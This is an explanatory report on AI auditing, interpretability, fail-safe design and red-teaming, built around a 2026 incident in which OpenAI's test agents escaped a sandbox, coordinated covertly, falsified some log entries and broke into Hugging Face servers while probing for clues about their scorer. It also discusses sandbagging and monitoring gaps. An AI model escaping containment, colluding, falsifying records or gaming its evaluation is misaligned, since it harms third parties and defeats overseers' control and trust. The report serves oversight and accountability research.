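# Auditing, interpretability, fail-safe design and red-teaming: do they reduce AI failures and restore trust?

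## What do AI failures cost in trust, and what would restoring it mean?

Auditing, interpretability, fail-safe design and red-teaming are the four remedies that companies and regulators usually propose after an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails. Auditors check a system or its maker against a standard. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model arrives at its outputs. Fail-safe design limits the harm when something goes wrong, and red teams attack a system so that its makers learn its weaknesses before anyone else does. Proponents tend to promise both fewer failures and a public that can trust the technology again. Either can happen without the other, because a company can fix a fault that the public never hears about or win back confidence without fixing anything.

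### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which means they could run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. The test, a benchmark named ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software with a weakness and told it to exploit that weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models at full strength. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without open internet access.

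Agents found flaws in a shared service inside the sandbox, which was meant to be sealed, and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

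OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had found a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had found the answers through a workaround, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check their method. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

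Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in, that the company did not know whose model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement. OpenAI admitted its role on July 21. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) stated that its own security team had discovered the activity. California's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an OpenAI conference talk to reconstruct a sequence that helps explain both versions. In that sequence, OpenAI investigated odd activity on its own network, asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Whichever account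 is right, OpenAI's alarm came on July 19, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The official response began with demands for documents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve its records. A coalition of attorneys general demanded more openness. Pennsylvania's announcement that it had joined, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released". OpenAI says that the main model was an internal prototype it never meant to release, and the outside researchers attribute about 95% of the agents to that model. The error matters because a rule that applies only when a company releases a product would not have covered this test.

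California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and on November 16 he sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading the public about how safely it tests, and created a public nuisance by testing in a way that endangers anyone with a networked computer. California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than the company had made public, as KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes. The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away profits from the risky ones,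 the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, from IBTimes UK, makes clear that the 80 cases are the company's own count of lost control and should not be read as 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has faced. That objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also broke into real systems.

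### What trust is, and when more of it helps

All this shows only that officials in several states no longer trust OpenAI's account of what happens in its tests. It doesn't measure what the public thinks or how people behave.

The standard definition of trust comes from a management paper, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. The last clause fits AI companies well, because hardly anyone outside them can watch their tests. The paper separates trust from the qualities that earn it, which are ability, benevolence (caring what happens to you) and integrity (keeping to principles you accept). These qualities make up the trustworthiness of a system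 or organisation, which can differ from how much people trust it.

California's complaint accuses OpenAI of weak containment (a failure of ability), a culture that puts growth before safety (a failure of benevolence) and misleading assurances (a failure of integrity). These charges call for different repairs. A better sandbox would address the containment charge but do very little to restore trust in OpenAI's integrity.

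Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, but nobody had asked Hugging Face whether it was willing to be exposed to OpenAI's cyber tests. Much of the argument over AI failures concerns people who, like Hugging Face, bear a risk without having chosen to use the product.

Reliance is what people do, and it can differ from what they feel. A clerk may distrust a program but follow it because the employer insists. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not fully determine it. It argues that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Too much trust leads people to misuse automation, and too little leads them to leave good automation unused. The review also argues that trust should be specific to a particular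 part or function. For example, someone could sensibly keep using ChatGPT to draft letters after July 2026 while believing very little of what OpenAI said about its sandboxes.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that 100 patients have a tumour that is visible on a scan, and that doctors working alone find 85 of them. A sound program would find 95 and an unsound one 60. Doctors who trust the program follow it, and doctors who do not trust it ignore it. (The example leaves out false alarms.)

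| Tumours found, out of 100 | Doctors trust the program | Doctors do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Program is sound | 95 | 85 |
| Program is unsound | 60 | 85 |

Doctors find 10 more tumours if they trust the sound program and 25 fewer if they trust the unsound one. A campaign that persuades doctors to trust the program, without anyone checking which kind it is, helps on average only if the chance that it is sound is above 25/35, or about 71%. Below that, the hospital does better with sceptical doctors. Other numbers would move the threshold, but there is always one as long as a bad system can do worse than the people it advises.

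"Restoring" trust is a slightly misleading phrase because it suggests a return to the earlier level. Anyone who believed before July that OpenAI's sandbox would contain its agents trusted it too much, and that belief should return only if the sandbox has changed. A better aim is to make AI systems more trustworthy, and for trust to rise only where they have become so.

### The four remedies

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated claims or standards, ending in a finding. A third-party audit is done by an auditor independent of both the developer and the customer. Audits address the gap between what an organisation claims and what it does, which insiders may overlook or have reasons to leave alone. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" in the statement announcing the break-in, and an auditor could have tested that claim beforehand. The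 METR and Redwood investigation was close to an audit, but not quite one. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions, mostly about how the agents had behaved, and the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates under study and could redact non-public information.

How much an auditor can find depends on a system's auditability, meaning how far its records, documentation and access arrangements allow it to be checked. Here the researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They handed much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents under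 study had falsified. All the falsifications the researchers found were small trials, but an auditor of such systems can no longer assume that the logs are accurate.

Interpretability covers methods for finding out how a model produces its outputs, including by examining its internal computations. It addresses faults that behaviour alone does not reveal, such as when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason and will go wrong once conditions change. An explanation, by contrast, gives a user or an affected person a reason for one particular output. A related method that takes less effort than examining a model's internals is to read the working notes, or chain of thought, that it writes before it acts. OpenAI had monitors that did this, but it had not connected them to the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current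 monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI refined the monitors for its review using what it had since learned about the incident.

Fail-safe design puts a system into a low-harm state when something goes wrong. It is meant for faults that nobody foresaw. One form is abstention, where a system declines to answer or act when its confidence is too low. Another is a fallback, where a person or a simpler or more restricted system takes over when the main system is judged unsafe. The ExploitGym agents had no good way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. OpenAI now says it is training models to stop safely when a task is broken. But stopping can also cause harm. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI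 models to analyze the attack logs, the providers' filters blocked the requests, and the staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by testers to make a system fail, so that its makers can fix or weigh the failures before others find them. It targets faults that ordinary use seldom triggers but a determined opponent would look for. ExploitGym was a related test of what the models could do to other software. Nobody had designed it as an attack on OpenAI's own sandbox, but the agents used it to attack the sandbox anyway. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product can cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testers remove such protections to see a model's full capability, so the most informative test is also the most dangerous to run.

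### From a found fault to restored trust

For any of these remedies to restore trust in a way worth having, five things have to happen.

1. The remedy finds a fault.
2. Someone with the authority to act learns of it.
3. That person changes a decision, for instance by delaying, restricting or withdrawing the system.
4. Failures become rarer or less harmful as a result.
5. People hear of the improvement and believe it.

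Fail-safe design can skip the first two steps when it works automatically, though someone still has to decide to build it in. Otherwise, the steps apply in order. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the break-in includes breakdowns at three of them.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Yet as late as July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or grasp why it mattered. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the board and moving through the network. People in a position to act now knew about the problem, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the decision did not change. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control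 of the shared service. This time OpenAI acted, taking the service offline, revoking credentials and closing the known routes before restarting the tests on July 7, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

OpenAI has since changed the default that failed on June 27. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models. These changed decisions are good evidence for the third step but weak evidence for the fourth. The figure of more than 80 losses of control does not settle the fourth step either way, because a company that looks harder will find more, and we can't calculate a rate without the number of test runs.

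OpenAI published a long technical report and let the outside researchers publish theirs on the same day, but this did not persuade California's lawyers. They dismissed the company's blog posts as "self-serving" and accused it of withholding the full list of incidents.

Each step therefore needs its own evidence. A red team's list of fifty faults supports the first step but not the other four. A survey that finds higher confidence after a company announces an audit bears only on the fifth. People can reach the fifth step without any of the others, as the doctors in the example do when they come to trust the unsound program. Even if each step succeeded four times in five, given that the one before it had, all five would succeed only about one time in three.

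The steps can also work against each other. A company that publishes its faults may lose trust, and sometimes it should. But if openness loses companies too much trust, they have a reason to stop looking for faults, or to stop letting others look. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They say this worry affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

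## How does an AI audit work, and do audits reduce failures?

Wijk and colleagues came to OpenAI after the break-in and had an incident to explain, but most auditors start without one. They settle the scope, choose a claim or standard to test, obtain access, run their tests and report a finding. The developer then applies a remedy, and ideally someone repeats the audit to check whether it worked. Published examples of repeat audits are rare. The best known concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

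### One audit from start to finish

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. It tested only how they labelled faces as male or female, and not other functions such as identifying people.

An auditor also needs something to judge the system against, such as a law, an industry standard or the company's own claims. None of the three companies had published accuracy figures for this function, so the auditors chose their own standard and tested whether the software worked equally well for women and men and for people with darker and lighter skin. An auditor who has already seen the results can pick a standard that gives the verdict they want. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues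 (2026) recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks in advance.

Buolamwini and Gebru had easy access to the systems, because they could send photographs to the same online services that paying customers used. Building the test set was harder, since existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and a wide spread of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale that the auditors then split into lighter and darker halves.

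Over all 1,270 faces, the three systems had error rates between 6.3% and 12.1%, but the rates differed widely by group. The systems misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The range was 0.7% to 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women.

The auditors sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after that first notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

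| Share of faces misclassified | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (audited) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (audited) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM (audited) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not audited) | no data | 31.4% | 0.0% | no data | 8.7% |
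| Kairos (not audited) | no data | 22.5% | 0.0% | no data | 6.6% |

This is good evidence that an audit can change a product. All three audited companies improved most for the group the audit had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak because nobody had tested either company in 2017, so they may have improved a lot, a little or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies deliberately rather than at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit, which makes it a poor example of a company unaffected by that audit. With only two such companies and no starting figures, it is impossible to separate the audit's effect from the progress the whole industry was making anyway.

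Reusing the same portraits is another problem. The companies did not have the test set, but the published paper explained how to rebuild it, and a company could have tuned its software to do well on official portraits. Error rates also depend on which cases are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17.0%.

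The auditors were also not fully independent. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when she helped to audit Microsoft, and Buolamwini measured the effect of her own earlier work. I don't think this matters much here, because any customer could repeat the queries, but it would matter more in an audit that relies on confidential records.

### How many faces make a finding?

When an audit breaks its results down by group, some groups soon become small. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether bad photographs explained the gap in error rates by looking separately at the South African portraits, which were of even quality and included both darker and lighter faces. Bad photographs did not explain it, since the three systems still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women. All three classified every lighter-skinned woman correctly, but that group made up only 6.2% of the 437 portraits,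 or about 27 faces.

If a system's true error rate for this group is *p*, the chance that it gets 27 faces right in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁷. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 10.5%, so the perfect score is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any true error rate from zero to about 10.5%. IBM's system, for example, misclassified 7.1% of lighter-skinned women across the whole test set, and a system with that error rate would still get 27 out of 27 about one time in seven. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor would need about 300 faces without a mistake.

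The main finding holds up under this kind of scrutiny. The full set had about 271 darker-skinned women, and IBM's error rate of 34.7% on them has a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 29% and 40%, far above the 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Ruling out a small fault takes hundreds of faces, though a few dozen can be enough to establish a large one.

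These intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if the test faces were a random sample of the people the software will be used on, but the test photographs show parliamentarians facing the camera in good light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### When the claim comes from the vendor

Unlike *Gender Shades*, a hospital in Michigan had company figures to check. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. In its own documents, Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83. This measures how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

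*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of those in which the patient had sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

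The researchers worked for a hospital that was a customer of Epic, so this was not quite a third-party audit, but they did not depend on Epic for evidence. They could find a fault that Epic's figures did not reveal because the hospital had its own record of who fell ill.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. In October 2022, more than a year later, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients is probably a sensible remedy, since patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals. It also makes outside checking harder, because a good result for one hospital's version may not hold for another's.

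### What an auditor can see

The face and sepsis audits worked from outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access, meaning that the auditor can send the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values it computes while running) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

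An auditor with access to a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards failure, then keep making the changes that push it furthest. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess, and would almost never try some of the inputs that cause failures because they look like gibberish.

Without access to the model's internals, an auditor also loses most ways of arguing that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor can collect a thousand answers that show no flattery and still not know whether the next one will. But if no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model has little to base its flattery on. That would be stronger evidence, though not proof, because the classifier may be too weak to find the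 signal.

An auditor who can only send queries also tests the model and its filters together, so if a filter is catching harmful answers, the auditor can't tell what the model would do without it. That would matter for a company like OpenAI, which runs its models with some safeguards switched off. A little more training can also bring back abilities that the developer thought it had removed, and the auditor needs deeper access to test for this.

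Google argued the opposite when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check a system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers a better defence of such black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves, and notes that they carry less risk than handing over the model.

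The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also want black-box tests, and they concede that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers of language models. The two papers still disagree about whether the extra scrutiny is worth the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their tools on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or bringing them on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its nuclear inspectors. But their case for deeper access rests mostly on what techniques that use it have achieved in research, rather than on comparisons of audits that different teams ran with and without it.

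Access is of little use to auditors if the developer kept poor records. A system is auditable when the developer has kept logs of what it did, records of which model, instructions and filters were running at the time, and documentation of the data it learned from. Auditors also need someone on the developer's staff who can explain why a release was approved.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report no serious problem and mean very different things. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. An auditor at a low level trusts much of what the company says, while an auditor at the highest level assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

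| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Standard tests turned up no glaring danger in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the internals, safety documents, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
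| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, staff and safety decisions | The company's claims are very probably true, and it has no large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is complying even if it has strong reasons to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

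Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions to show the difference. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither statement would rule out a second, more dangerous system that the company had not mentioned.

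In January 2026 the paper counted METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first audits at AAL-1. It recommended that level as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 looked very difficult at the time, and AAL-4 infeasible. The paper's rough cost estimates run from $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, through $1 million or more for AAL-2, to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could expect some of that business. (Who should pay auditors, and who should choose them, is a problem in its own right.)

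The scale makes audit reports easier to compare, but it ranks audits by the auditors' time, access and independence, not by how many faults they find. An AAL-2 audit would probably catch more faults than an AAL-1 audit, but how many more is unknown, so a buyer can't easily judge whether the extra cost is worthwhile.

### Why audit the company as well as the model?

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms of it. The auditor may test the flagship product but not a riskier internal version. A company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination, for example when a chatbot that refuses harmful requests becomes part of an agent that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking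 steps. Even if the public product is well defended, a thief may be able to copy the weights from a poorly secured server and run them without safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument closely. An auditor who tested the public version of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have correctly given it a clean report. The weaknesses were in how OpenAI tested an internal prototype and how its staff handled an alert, and a test of the public product would not have covered either.

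Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's governance and computing hardware as well as its models. Governance includes who can stop a release and what staff say happens in practice. Hardware matters because an auditor who can account for a company's computing power could notice undisclosed training runs. Auditing a whole company takes much more than auditing a face-analysis system, which requires a good set of photographs. It requires experts in security, biology and management, and a company willing to let them in.

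### What audits miss

An audit finding applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Brundage and colleagues describe most outside assessments at the end of 2025 as one-off snapshots, and note that companies often updated their systems without giving assessors access to the new version. They propose that an audit result should lapse when the facts behind it change, much as an aviation certificate needs amending when an airline changes its operations. Auditors would review management once or twice a year, return after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor the parts that change daily. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a result. Auditors could not keep up with a fresh audit for every new instruction to a chatbot, but ignoring all such changes would soon make a certificate worthless.

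Even a flawless audit misses harms outside its scope. The companies in *Gender Shades* fixed much of what the auditors measured, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found a related fault in a different task. Many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Such errors can lead police to the wrong person. Accuracy is also not the only concern, since a more accurate system is a better tool for surveillance. By June 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had all stopped or paused sales of face recognition to police, which went beyond fixing the errors measured in *Gender Shades*.

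Even an audit with a wide scope can miss some harms. Brundage and colleagues cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but they deliberately leave out slower effects, such as people losing skills as they hand tasks over to AI. An auditor would probably struggle to attribute such a change to one company.

The hardest systems to audit are those that behave differently when tested. Sometimes the developer is responsible, since a company that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can guard against this by keeping their questions secret and including distinctive strings of text in them, which let auditors check later whether a model was trained on the questions. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for instance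 to avoid a safety restriction by appearing less capable than it is.

An auditor who can only query a model has little defence against sandbagging, because the auditor sees only the false performance. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internals. The ExploitGym agents give some reason to take the problem seriously, because their mistaken beliefs about the scorer influenced what they did.

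## How much is an auditor's approval worth?

Suppose that 70% of AI systems are sound and that an auditor examines 1,000 of them. The auditor passes 95% of the sound systems (665 out of 700) but also 50% of the unsound ones (150 out of 300). Of the 815 systems that pass, 665 are sound, so a pass raises a buyer's confidence that a system is sound only from 70% to about 82%. If the auditor passed only 10% of the unsound systems, a pass would raise that confidence to about 96%.

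| Share of unsound systems that pass | Sound systems with a pass | Unsound systems with a pass | Chance that an approved system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 665 | 270 | 71% |
| 50% | 665 | 150 | 82% |
| 10% | 665 | 30 | 96% |

If *f* is the false-pass rate, the share of unsound systems that pass, then the chance that an approved system is sound is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.3*f*). Almost all the improvement in that chance has to come from lowering *f*. An auditor who passed every sound system and still passed half the unsound ones would raise the chance only from 81.6% to 82.4%. In the earlier hospital example, trusting the program was the better choice only if the chance that it was sound exceeded 25/35, or 71.4%. An auditor with a false-pass rate of 90% would leave that chance at 71.1%, so the hospital should ignore the certificate.

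An auditor may pass an unsound system because they miss the fault, which is mostly a matter of access and skill, or because they see it and play it down, which is why independence matters. The right to publish matters because a company could otherwise hire several auditors and release only the most favourable report. Suppose it hires two honest auditors who each pass half of all unsound systems and make their mistakes independently. An unsound system then gets at least one pass 75% of the time, and the chance that an approved system is sound falls from 82% to about 76%.

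Measuring a false-pass rate requires checking the same systems again, more thoroughly. Even the AI Assurance Levels don't come with such a rate, so outsiders mostly have to judge an AI audit by the terms on which the auditor worked.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026 those terms were usually poor. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators also faced limits on what they could publish. METR (2026) noted in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. A contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety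 ecosystem with external testing* (2025) requires assessors to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring embedded assessors into his company. These are outside evaluators who have continuing access inside a developer instead of just running a short test before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

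Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture and pays for its work. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either firm's press release.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), looks much stronger. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level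 access*, METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thought the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has set up three levels of access, and at the lowest, where SecureBio works, evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. The worth of a review by "independent evaluators" of an Anthropic model therefore depends partly on which level they worked at. The exception for architecture could also matter, since a model's architecture affects how well people can monitor its reasoning. But METR can object publicly to a redaction, which makes redactions harder to abuse.

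### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three nonprofit or research groups that evaluate AI models (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Their work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

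| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models, training records and staff; six people for four months | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact for confidentiality but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Snapshots of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
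| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | A report under its own editorial control, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, in detail not yet public | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

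The restriction on Transluce seems to conflict with the reason for having embedded assessors. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the public would learn nothing from Transluce about an internal prototype like the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. That helps get a decision changed, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the committee acted.

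Apollo's conversations with staff also come with conditions. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages can show how staff actually handled a warning, such as the June 27 alert that did not stop the ExploitGym tests.

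OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it has some protection against quiet obstruction because it will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

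In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which is the largest gap in the arrangement. In June and July the people and procedures failed at least as badly as the sandbox did, and an assessor could report favourably on every item in the table without examining the people or the procedures.

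The November terms improve on OpenAI's recent practice because they at least let Apollo and Transluce explain how redactions affect their conclusions. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

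### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. In a statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company had told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

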